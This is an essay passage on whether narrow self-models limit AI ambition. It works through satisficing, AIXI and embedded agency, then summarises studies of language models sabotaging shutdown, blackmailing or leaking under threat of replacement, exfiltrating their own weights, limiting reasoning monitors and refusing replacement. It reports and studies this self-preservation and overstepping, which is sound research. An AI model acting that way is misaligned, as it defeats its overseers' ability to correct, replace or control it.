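If the trouble comes from squeezing out the last fraction of a percent, an obvious remedy is to tell the system not to bother. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A maximiser looks for the best plan, and a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, V(o) \;\ge\; \tau$$

If $\tau$ is 60 intact years, the brick can lie still, because doing so already gives it 62.8. Readers discussing the paperclip case under *Superintelligence 12* liked this approach. One argued that people satisfice all the time, because finding the best answer to everything would leave them unable to act. Another doubted that anybody would pay for the electricity to run a machine that never stopped optimising.

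The weakness of the threshold is that it rules out only the plans that score below it. With a threshold of 60 years, the brick can pass by lying motionless, but it can also pass by taking over the town, which scores 95.1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that building a powerful agent to pursue the goal is a surefire way to satisfice, or meet the threshold. A brick could reach its 60 years by creating a second machine that does nothing but protect bricks.

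The system's choice among acceptable plans therefore depends on the order in which it considers them. If it starts with "do nothing" and works up through plans that use more and more energy, it will usually stop early. But then the safety comes from the order, and somebody has to design that order and choose $\tau$. When $\tau$ is 96, neither lying still nor ordinary protection is enough, so the brick starts considering plans further down the table.

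Other readers suggested limiting the means the AI could use. It could have a fixed energy budget and work area, and could stop once it was, say, 95% sure it had made ten paperclips. One reader proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or stopping the world from going on as usual. He argued that an AI that couldn't understand the second half of that instruction couldn't understand the first half either. He is probably right, but getting a system to adopt all of it as a goal is harder than getting the system to understand the instruction, and "as usual" has to cover many things that nobody listed.

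### What language models do when someone is about to switch them off

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems to solve on a computer, and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

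Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since models with a job to complete could have seen the shutdown as an obstacle. When they reran the test with an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, o3 stopped interfering altogether. If o3 had valued survival for its own sake, the clearer wording should have made less difference.

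This counts against comparing o3 to the self-preserving brick. It counts less against Russell's argument, because his coffee machine doesn't value survival either and resists only because it has coffee to fetch. A model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving much as he described. But clarifying the instruction with a sentence can be enough to remove the incentive, at least in that model and on that task. In a later paper, Palisade tested more models with more explicit instructions. Some still interfered with shutdown, in up to 97% of runs, and the rates changed a good deal with the wording.

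Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, in others the company's aims conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and in some both were true. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. Either condition alone was enough to produce some of this behaviour, and in one version with both, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few ethical ways to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, and they reported no sign of such behaviour in real use, so the percentages are not estimates of how often it would happen in practice.

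None of these tests examines the model's internals. *The Veto Variable*, from September 2026, still treats it as an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. The brick example suggests a behavioral test that could help. An agent that resists only to finish a job should resist less as the job gets shorter, and not at all once it has submitted its last answer. An agent that values staying on for its own sake would keep resisting even with nothing left to do.

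## Whether a narrow self-model limits a system's goals

A system that wants to stay on needs some idea of which thing has to stay on. For the self-preserving brick, that thing is a particular lump of clay. The brick's self-model includes both this idea and the belief that bricks lie still. People who find the brick reassuring mostly have the second belief in mind. They feel that a system with such a modest view of itself is unlikely to try to run the world.

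### Ignorant, modest or small

"Self-model" can mean what a system knows about its own situation and powers. A narrow self-model in this sense has gaps. The mistaken brick, for example, doesn't know it has a network connection.

"Self-model" can also mean a system's self-concept, its view of what kind of thing it is. A narrow self-concept is a modest one, such as "I am a brick, and bricks lie still". This matters a great deal if the system chooses actions by working out what a thing of its kind would do, but a system that scores outcomes and picks the best uses its self-concept only as one more belief for making predictions.

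"Self-model" can also mean the boundary of what counts as "me". For a brick, that boundary could contain only its own clay, the whole wall, or every brick from the same kiln. A narrow self-model in this sense includes very little. In the simple picture of an agent, the boundary affects the goal only if the criterion $V$ refers to the system, because the boundary then determines what $V$ counts.

A system with a "narrow self-model" could know little about its own situation and abilities, see itself as having a humble role, or count very little as part of itself. Any one of these can occur without the others. A night porter might know every alarm code in the hotel and regard the whole building as part of himself, yet think of himself as a humble servant. A language model might know that it runs on a company's servers and can send email, yet take "I" to mean only the present conversation.

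The argument for safety goes like this:

1. A system's ambition comes from how it sees itself.
2. This system sees itself as a brick, which has no ambitions, and it will go on seeing itself that way.
3. So this system has no ambition, and won't develop any.

People tend to leave out the second half of premise 2, but without it the conclusion might not hold next week.

### Ambition without a self

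A paperclip maximiser is a problem for the first premise. Its $V$ depends only on the number of paperclips, and it needs a model of itself for the same reason it needs a model of forklifts, to know what it can lift. Suppose it has used up all the other metal it can reach, including everyone else's, and its own hardware contains enough steel for 40,000 more paperclips. If it can set up a machine to finish the job, it will have itself melted down, because $V$ gives no weight to its survival except as a means of making paperclips.

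A person can also think of himself as a mere instrument of God or of history and still have enormous plans.

AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser that Armstrong used in his argument, has no place for itself in its model of the world. At each step it sends out an action and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate, and predicts by mixing them all together:

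$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\; \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu$ is one candidate environment, and $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability it assigns to the percepts $e$ if AIXI takes the actions $a$. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected reward under this mixture.

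Each environment model $\nu$ takes the actions as input and doesn't have to model how they are produced. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such a player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same material, so the world can damage her and she can improve herself.

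AIXI can't consider the hypothesis that it is in Emmy's position. It considers only worlds that a program can compute, and no program can compute what AIXI computes, so none of those worlds has an AIXI running in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about a second AIXI. If one AIXI met another, the true environment would fall outside the class that either of them considers.

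The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its head "just to see what happens". AIXI cannot represent the possibility that anything in the outside world could change its computations.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue on the forum LessWrong, describes how an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head could also be dangerous to people. If AIXI's engineers reward it by pressing a button, then with enough data it would learn that humans do the pressing, and that its best policy is to seize the button and neutralise anybody who might interfere. If they try to teach it to stay away from a cliff by punishing it when it gets close, it would learn that their hands move towards the punishment button each time, and infer that the punishments might stop if the hands were gone.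 AIXI only needs to learn which events in the world go with reward to reach these conclusions, and doesn't need to reason about itself.

One commenter on the dialogue suggests multiplying AIXI's utility by zero if a certain computer ever stops working. AIXI would then behave as if it had a "genocidally dangerous fear of death", without understanding that the computer had anything to do with itself. The self-preserving brick wouldn't need a self either, since $V$ can refer to the lump of clay by its position in the wall.

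The dialogue argues that machines like AIXI couldn't understand how a change to their hardware would change their thinking, so they would never redesign themselves into something far more intelligent. It therefore considers them implausible candidates for either a friendly or an unfriendly superintelligence, and it doesn't conclude that they would take over the world. The missing self-model does limit such a machine, but it limits what the machine can achieve more than what it will attempt. A machine that can't redesign itself could still hurt the people standing between it and a button.

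People also disagree about how completely AIXI lacks a self-model. Another commenter says that Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, thinks the agent would see itself through its own camera and could then model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, so a total of 0.97 would mean a 3% chance that no next percept arrives. AIXI can therefore in a sense expect to die, even though it can't model its own body.

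The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it is partly true of systems that work by playing a character. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to produce what a helpful assistant would say. Its output therefore depends partly on something like a guess about what this character would do next. If the character were a brick, the most likely output would be silence. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper by the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, goes as far as to say that self-models cause behaviour. In such a system, the self-concept plays part of the role that $V$ plays in the simple picture. How large a part presumably depends on how much later training rewards the system for getting results rather than staying in character.

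### Would the mistaken brick find out?

Even if the first premise holds for some brick, that brick will behave well only as long as it keeps the same opinion of itself. It is supposed to be better than any human at working out what is true, so it could revise that opinion.

Suppose a wire carries the brick's output to a lamp across the street, which lights up for 1 and stays dark for 0. The brick can see the lamp. At first it thinks the odds are a million to one against it having any control over the lamp. If it has none, the lamp should match its output about half the time, so each match doubles the odds that it does have control. After 20 matches the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour, so a superhuman reasoner would soon be confident that it controls the lamp.

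AIXI might run such a test deliberately. A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* imagines it discovering a large computer whose outputs always match its own, then tinkering with some trivial part of the machine to see if the match breaks.

But the lamp provides evidence only if the brick varies its output. If the brick always chooses "lie here", the lamp never changes, and both hypotheses predict that equally well. Because the brick is mistaken about itself, it never tries the other outputs that would correct the mistake.

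Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI can get stuck like this. They gave it a "dogmatic" prior, a set of starting weights that makes it nearly certain that any departure from a given policy will lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays far enough above zero. It never discovers its mistake, because it learns to predict the results of actions it takes but generally not of actions it doesn't take. The policy could even be to do nothing, if doing nothing brings enough reward. The proof depends on a perverse choice of starting weights, and Leike and Hutter say that making AIXI explore more would reduce the problem. But the result shows that a system with unlimited computing power can still hold false beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently.

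Thinking harder can even make things worse. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It first searches for a proof that taking the five would get it $5 and taking the ten would get it nothing. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect no such proof to exist, but it does:

1. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. So if the agent takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true.
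2. If the agent found the proof, it would take the five, and this would make what it had proved true.
3. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that when a proof of a statement would guarantee that the statement is true, the statement can in fact be proved.
4. So an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the five.

A brick could make a similar mistake by concluding "if I moved, it would do no good". The example relies on an odd decision rule. An agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds would take the ten in this simple case, although according to the paper, misleading proofs can be short too.

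Adding a little uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. The paper describes an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Since a damaged agent would also do badly in other ways, it expects going right to turn out badly. The brick might likewise think that only an earthquake could make it move, and conclude that moving is dangerous.

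A better remedy is to make the agent take every action now and then, so that it sees what happens. Training by reward usually involves something similar, because the system has to try different outputs before the training can strengthen the good ones. A brick that learned this way would have moved before and seen the results. A system seems more likely to keep a false belief that it is powerless if it learned about itself from reading or from what somebody told it.

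### When nothing seems to matter

A system that believes it has only one option is safer than one that believes it has many options and that none of them matters, although the two beliefs sound equally safe. The mistaken brick has the first belief, so it lies still.

Suppose a brick assigns a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the idea that its outputs affect the world. Let $c$ be the score it expects if they don't, and $Q(a)$ the score it expects from action $a$ if they do. The expected score of $a$ is

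$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\, Q(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The brick picks the action with the highest $Q(a)$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If trying has no downside, a brick that is 99.9999% sure it is powerless will do exactly what it would do if it knew it controlled the power grid.

The self-preserving brick stood to gain about 32 years of intact existence from protection. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its outputs do anything, trying to secure that protection has an expected gain of about 17 minutes. It will hold back only if trying would shorten its expected intact existence by more than that.

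If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, all actions tie. Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior", under which nothing AIXI does during a finite lifetime changes the reward it expects. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties, so it might do nothing or it might send random emails for its whole lifetime.

*AIXI and Existential Despair*, another LessWrong post, argues that a physical approximation of AIXI could reach nearly this state by good reasoning. One way for the machine to explain its observations is that its outputs control a wire. Another is that the laws of physics, which also govern the machine, already determine what the wire does, so its outputs have no additional effect. Both explanations predict the same observations, but the post estimates that the second takes about 10,000 fewer bits to describe, so it gets almost all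 of the weight.

Because this explanation treats every action alike, it can't guide the machine's choices. Those choices depend instead on other explanations that have very little weight, some of which are silly. Under one of them, the outputs usually have no effect, but a particular string of 19 binary digits brings a large reward. The machine tries the string, gets nothing and moves on to the next string. According to the post, the machine can be expected to behave "completely erratically".

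Commenters raised two objections. The first is that every explanation in which a string brings a reward should have an equally simple counterpart in which it brings a penalty, so these explanations might cancel out. The post had already called a full cancellation of this sort "outlandishly unlikely". The second is that AIXI's standard definition treats actions as given, so explaining them takes no bits, and that an agent with full control of its actions could ignore the possibility that physics determines them. The machine would act as though its outputs matter if the objectors are right and act strangely if they are wrong, so it would not be inert in either case.

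The post also considers whether the machine might behave sensibly because it never works out how it is related to its own hardware, but warns that relying on an AI failing to realise something is "very fragile". The same warning applies to any plan that depends on a powerful system being wrong about what it is.

### Does a superintelligence have to know itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the mistaken brick isn't a superintelligence. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anything they would call a superintelligence must be extremely good at modelling itself. It would think about its own computations, improve its habits of thought and predict how its behaviour will affect its surroundings. They think a mind could do this without being conscious, just as a robot arm works without blood.

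They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Steering well requires knowing what one's own actions do, so their claim is partly true by definition. The claim is less obviously true of a system that only predicts, such as the self-unaware oracle that Byrnes sketched.

Modelling oneself as part of the world can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its percepts as a single stream. In a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it, an adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which this version never becomes reliably confident of the rule. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for environments with no randomness. An agent that chose its own actions might never produce such a sequence, so it is unclear how much the result matters in practice.

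Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI systems to drift towards self-models that help them predict their own behaviour. An AI that sees itself as one continuous being should eventually revise that idea if it keeps finding that it remembers nothing from its other conversations. But the most useful self-model isn't always the most accurate. They suggest that a tidy but false self-model may be more stable than a messy but true one until its errors cause enough trouble. Similarly, the London Underground map gets most distances wrong, which doesn't matter to passengers travelling by train but would mislead someone using it to walk.

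Language models already hold false beliefs about themselves, or at least state them. Models from other companies have claimed to be ChatGPT, a reasonable guess for a system trained on an internet full of ChatGPT's conversations. This error barely affects how well a model explains photosynthesis, so that task wouldn't correct it. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models often prefer to keep even a self-contradictory identity once their instructions contain it, though stronger models do so less.

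A system may also have no reason of its own to check whether its self-model is accurate. Information helps an agent pursue a goal only if it could change what the agent does. A brick that thinks lying still is its only option expects to lie still whatever it learns, so by its own standards checking is a waste of effort.

However, something other than the brick could correct its self-model. The process that made it better than any human at understanding the world presumably corrected a great many mistakes without the brick having to want them corrected. Once people start using the brick, any of them can tell it about the network connection. A false self-model therefore seems most likely to last in a system that does short, self-contained tasks, where being wrong about itself doesn't affect the results. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about a system that spends months getting a drug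 approved, because nearly every step would test its beliefs about what it can do.

### A small self and a selfish one

Some people have the opposite worry, that a narrow self-model makes a system selfish. If the brick counts only its own clay as "me", it sees the street, the town and everyone in it only as things that might help or hurt it. The self-preserving brick was willing to take over a housing estate to stay intact for 32 more years. If it had counted the estate as part of itself, it would have defended the estate.

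This is true of the self-preserving brick, because its $V$ protects whatever is inside the boundary, but it isn't true of small selves in general. A firefighter knows exactly where her body ends and still goes into the burning building, because she wants to save the people inside. The paperclip maximiser has no special concern for itself, wherever the boundary runs, and would take the estate for its metal.

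A larger self does not guarantee kindness either. People regard their hair and teeth as parts of themselves, but they cut their hair and sometimes have teeth removed. An AI that counted humanity as part of itself might treat people the same way. Kulveit and his co-authors give the similar example of copies of one AI that think of themselves as a single mind and could sacrifice individual copies, much as a hive sacrifices bees.

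They treat the boundary as an open question for AI in a way that it isn't for people. A human has one body and one stream of memories, and these mark out roughly the same self. With a language model, "I" could refer to any of several things, and self-preservation would mean something different for each:

| What the AI counts as itself | What self-preservation could involve |
|---|---|
| Its weights, the numbers that training produced | Stopping anyone from altering or deleting them |
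| Its persona, the character it plays | Getting its prompts or transcripts into the training data of later models |
| The present conversation | Keeping the conversation going |
| The family of models it belongs to | Little resistance to a successor, since being replaced is like growing older |

The paper makes no prediction for the conversation, so that entry is an inference from the other three. All four AIs could have the same wish to survive, but only the one that identifies with its weights has an obvious reason to fight an update. In the tests where models resorted to blackmail, some learned that the company planned to replace them. Kulveit and his co-authors think that some of the most dramatic of these results came from models treating replacement as something like death, when they could also see it as an ordinary stage of life. They report that telling a model which of the four identities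 it has can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

An AI that borrows its self-model from humans will also misjudge its position. Suppose it suspects that a user is trying to trick it. A person might refuse and explain why. But a chat user can often rewind the conversation and try again, knowing what made the AI suspicious, while the AI remembers nothing of the first attempt. A fixed policy that reveals little may work better. The AI has the same goal in both cases, so an accurate self-model can change a system's behavior without changing its goals.

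Companies currently tend to train models to have fixed and fairly narrow identities. Kulveit and his co-authors consider this prudent insofar as it makes models harder to manipulate and safer to offer to the public, but they believe that settling AI identities too early could do harm. They suspect that an AI whose sense of self included humanity, or one that saw itself as deeply compassionate, might be better for people in the long run. A model trained to think of itself as a limited assistant might never develop either kind of identity. They want researchers to keep access to older and more flexible models, partly to study how identities change between generations. Their view of larger selves is only a suspicion, and the examples of the hive and the teeth are reasons to be careful with it.

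Narrow identities may not last, because companies also want systems that can divide a job among many copies. If a model that sees itself as a single conversation directs forty copies of itself, each report from a copy is evidence against that view.

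## Experiments that change what language models say they are

Nobody can build a superhuman intelligence with a narrow self-model and observe it, but researchers can change what a language model says it is and leave most of the rest alone. A few hundred worked examples are enough, because a model learns to answer "What are you?" in much the same way as it learns to answer anything else. If the model then behaves differently in situations the examples didn't cover, greater intelligence can't be the cause, since the model is about as capable as before.

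Extra training tends to make a model slightly worse at other things, so these experiments need to check whether capability changed too. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded five small models for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" as a person would. They trained a second copy of each model with the reward reversed, and did all the training with five random seeds, the numbers that fix its chance elements. When they asked one model whether it felt anxious about its existence ending, the first version said yes and the second said it had no self to be anxious about. In about four-fifths of the comparisons on standard tests, the version that claimed feelings scored higher than the other version or less than 2% lower. But it did worse on a test of truthfulness in all five models, so capability stayed only roughly fixed.

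These experiments are also only a partial test, because none of the models understands everything better than people do, and a model that says it is something may not believe it.

### Claiming to be more

In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. They reasoned that developers will one day call their models AGI, and that the models will then do whatever they would do if they believed it.

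Rivera and Africa used GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained each model on 600 questions and answers about its identity, mixed with 600 ordinary requests that it had answered itself, to protect its general abilities. They trained a matched control to deny being AGI and a third version to claim to be artificial superintelligence (ASI). They checked by hand that the identity answers contained no vocabulary about resisting shutdown, escaping or undermining oversight.

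The researchers then gave each model working tools and ran it through ten scenarios twice, producing 20 transcripts per model. In every scenario, a second AI tried to draw out bad behaviour and a third graded the result. On a composite measure of how concerning the behaviour was, the GPT-4.1 model that claimed to be AGI averaged 5.35, compared with 3.90 for the control.

In one scenario, the model discovers that its developers are about to retrain it and that it has a way to send files out. The AGI version fetched its own weights and sent them to an outside server in both runs. Neither the control nor GPT-4.1 before any of the training did this. But the AGI version showed no clear change in scenarios that had a shutdown script but no threat to retrain the model or replace its goals. So claiming to be AGI seems to have made GPT-4.1 more protective of its goals or character than of its continued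 operation. Two runs per scenario is weak evidence, though.

In the open models, by contrast, the gap between the AGI version and the control was within the margin of error, at +0.25 for Qwen3-30B and −0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models scored fairly high whatever they had learned to say about themselves. In these scenarios, the grander claim of being ASI had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-30B, and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores moved by less than the margin of error.

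The experiment borrowed its method from *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same three models on 600 examples to say they were conscious and had feelings. GPT-4.1 normally denies both. The researchers then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. After training, GPT-4.1 sometimes said it was sad about being shut down. It also said it wanted lasting memory and more independence, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. Its stated views on having a body and on people deliberately trying to make it misbehave didn't clearly change. The open models' answers shifted in the same directions, but less.

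GPT-4.1 acted on these preferences only mildly. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a plan for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It did so openly, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences. These actions are much less drastic than sending its weights to another server. A model can acquire quite a few preferences about its own treatment without becoming very ambitious.

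### Claiming to be less

Rivera and Africa also ran three of Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment scenarios, in which the harmful action is blackmail, a leak or murder. The versions of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 that claimed to be AGI or ASI were more harmful overall than the controls, while the claim made no consistent difference to Qwen3-30B. Unexpectedly, a control version of GPT-4.1 trained to deny being AGI blackmailed much less often than GPT-4.1 without that training.

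Of all these results, this one is closest to the brick. The model had roughly the same abilities as before, but it described itself more modestly and did less harm. If a language model works partly by predicting what its character would do next, the obvious explanation is that a character who keeps saying it is only a limited program is unlikely to blackmail anyone.

Rivera and Africa suggest that training the model to deny being AGI may have partly suppressed the behaviour, or that GPT-4.1's tendency to blackmail may be so fragile that nearly any further training would remove it. Training a version on 600 geography questions would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-4.1 also presumably didn't model itself as AGI to begin with, so the training may only have made its existing self-model more prominent. The drop in blackmail appeared in one scenario, after one training run.

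The drop also makes it harder to compare the AGI versions with the controls. When a control behaves better than the untrained model, some of the gap between it and the AGI version comes from the control's improvement. That improvement can't explain the weight theft, because the untrained model didn't steal its weights either.

Chua and colleagues trained a model to make an even humbler claim, that it was running on a toaster. According to one of the researchers, its behaviour didn't differ significantly from the untrained model's. This is consistent with the paperclip maximiser, which would care about facts about its own hardware only when they affected its plan. But the untrained GPT-4.1 hadn't complained about being shut down, so these tests could show little reduction in ambition. The blackmail scenario left more room for improvement. Saying that it runs on a toaster is also different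 from saying that it is one, and a model that believes its hardware is modest needn't have modest goals.

### Moving the boundary of "I"

A self-model can also be narrow because it counts very little as "me". In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to take "I" to mean one of five things, which were the model's weights, its one running process, its whole model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the "I" was, what would count as the same "I" and when it would end. Another AI checked that no dialogue expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

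Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things and keep the others without harming the model's work, for example by deleting the weights and substituting different ones that did the job equally well. They also asked whether the model would accept being shut down and replaced by an identical copy, and whether it would approve making an extra copy of itself that nobody needed. The table gives averages over the five models. The first column of figures shows how much more often, in percentage points, a version refused the change that would end what it called "I" than the untrained models did.

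| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusing its own end | Accepts an identical replacement | Approves a spare copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified (untrained) | | 47% | 15% |
| Weights | 45 | 74% | 53% |
| Model family | 27 | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | 8 | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | 24 | 84% | 45% |
| One running process | 52 | 11% | 24% |

The models that identified with a single running process had the narrowest sense of self and objected most to that process ending. They also refused nearly every replacement, even by a perfect copy, because they didn't consider a copy to be them. The other versions treated their current deployment as expendable as long as what they called "I" survived elsewhere, and they were keener for more of themselves to exist.

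Models with a narrow self-model therefore tried to preserve themselves but were less inclined to spread. The self-preserving brick would likewise have no reason of its own to want a copy if it didn't count the copy as itself. Hao and Ho found the same pattern when they asked models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the untrained models made the successor an independent system that followed the operator. The single-process versions did so in 86% of cases, and the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46%. In most of the remaining cases, these last versions chose to train the successor as their own continuation.

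However, the narrow versions increased the share of their own kind of identity in a successor's training data 69% of the time when Hao and Ho let them adjust the mix. This can't have been self-preservation in any ordinary sense, because no successor could be the same running process.

The family versions became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse changes to anything other than their family. This supports the suggestion by Kulveit and his co-authors that a model which identifies with its lineage needn't see replacement as death. A few plain statements about identity also altered which changes the models refused, so resistance to change isn't a fixed quantity that comes with intelligence.

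The dialogues contained no preferences, but their statements about when the "I" would end may have implied one. In human writing, people generally try to avoid their own end, so a model that has read a great deal of it could infer a wish to continue. This doesn't undermine the result, but it makes it less mysterious that preferences appeared.

Kulveit and his co-authors gave models new identities by changing the models' instructions. They found that a new identity can matter as much as a new goal, but this depends heavily on which identities and goals are compared. Telling a model to sabotage its employer would presumably matter more than telling it that it was a conversation. In one of their experiments, a model's description of its own nature also shifted with the assumptions of the person it was talking to, even when the conversation had nothing to do with AI. An identity that changes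 this easily might not last. However, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reported a preference for keeping a contradictory identity, which was weaker but still present in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### How such things behave

The experiments so far changed what kind of thing the model says it is, which is the first half of "I am a brick, and bricks lie still." Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the second half, what the model learns about how things of that kind behave. They suspected that a model that reads thousands of stories about treacherous AIs, and then learns that it is an AI, might conclude that it should be treacherous.

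One experiment compared four models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

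The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model must design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers kept the other situations out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

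| What the model read | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the effect of the good ones spread to the held-back questions. The small rise in bad choices from bad examples disappeared after the models were trained to act as assistants, and the model that had read about badly behaved AIs then made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Most of the benefit of good examples lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text.

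This is decent evidence that a model's idea of what AIs are like affects its choices when someone tells it that it is an AI. It is weaker evidence that the effect depends on a self-concept, because the documents also explained why the AI in the story rejected the other option, and a model could learn those arguments without forming any view of itself. The well-behaved models also lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability, so capability again stayed only roughly fixed.

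### Is it just an act?

A sceptic could say that a model trained to claim consciousness is only role-playing a conscious AI, and Chua and colleagues take this objection seriously. When they instructed GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, instead of training it to claim consciousness, its preferences generally moved in the same directions as the trained model's, and by much more.

A reader of their work asked the original GPT-4.1, without the extra training, to rate how good or bad 20 things would be for a "conscious AI", such as having its weights deleted or its reasoning monitored. The ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the shifts that the training had produced. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 had already learned a view of how people should treat conscious AIs, and the training only taught it to class itself as one. The test used only one prompt and one answer, but the explanation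 is plausible. It also reduces the conflict between role-play and the idea that self-concepts affect behaviour, because one way a self-concept could affect behaviour is by leading the model to work out what such a character would want.

Rivera and Africa accept that their model seemed to be role-playing an AGI, but reply that this won't matter much once the model really is one. Role-played actions can have real effects even before then, for example if the model copies its weights to another server. But knowing that a self-concept is a role does help predict how long it will last, because if one instruction can start the role, another can stop it.

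The training might also teach something other than the intended claim. One reader of Rivera and Africa's work pointed out that companies announcing AGI often sound like hucksters, so a model that learns to say "I am AGI" may learn to act like a con artist. Another thought the training would teach the models to be dishonest. Rivera and Africa's side conceded that arrogance may be part of the claim, and suggested a control model that humbly claims to be AGI.

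Training GPT-4.1 to say it is a toaster, a false claim but not a boast, made no significant difference to its preferences. This is weak evidence that learning to tell lies about itself isn't enough to change them. But Chua and colleagues mostly tested what models said they wanted, and nobody has reported giving a model trained to call itself a toaster control of its own weights. As a remedy, the first reader proposed training a model on news reports in which leading computer scientists agree that a certain system is AGI, and only then teaching it that it is that system. The model would then have evidence for the claim without having practiced bragging.

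Ordinary training can make models misbehave even when it never mentions identity. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that teaching models harmless web and programming tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. After such training, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 17% less often on one safety test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained to write insecure code mastered that task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, and stopping the training early avoided the misbehaviour.

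A matched control deals with much of this problem, because it goes through the same amount of training. The modest GPT-4.1's drop in blackmail was measured against an untrained model, so it lacks that safeguard. Still, the side effects in those other studies made models more harmful, while this model became less harmful. Hao and Ho's results are harder to attribute to training in general, because damage from training wouldn't single out whichever thing a model had just learned to call "I". In 14 of 20 cases, the versions became less likely to refuse changes to the other things.

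One reader of Chua and colleagues' work wondered whether the effect depended on the style of the training examples, which didn't sound like anything an AI would say. One of the researchers tried again with answers in the model's own style, and the effect got stronger. Those answers also contained more about consciousness, so the style may not have been why the effect grew.

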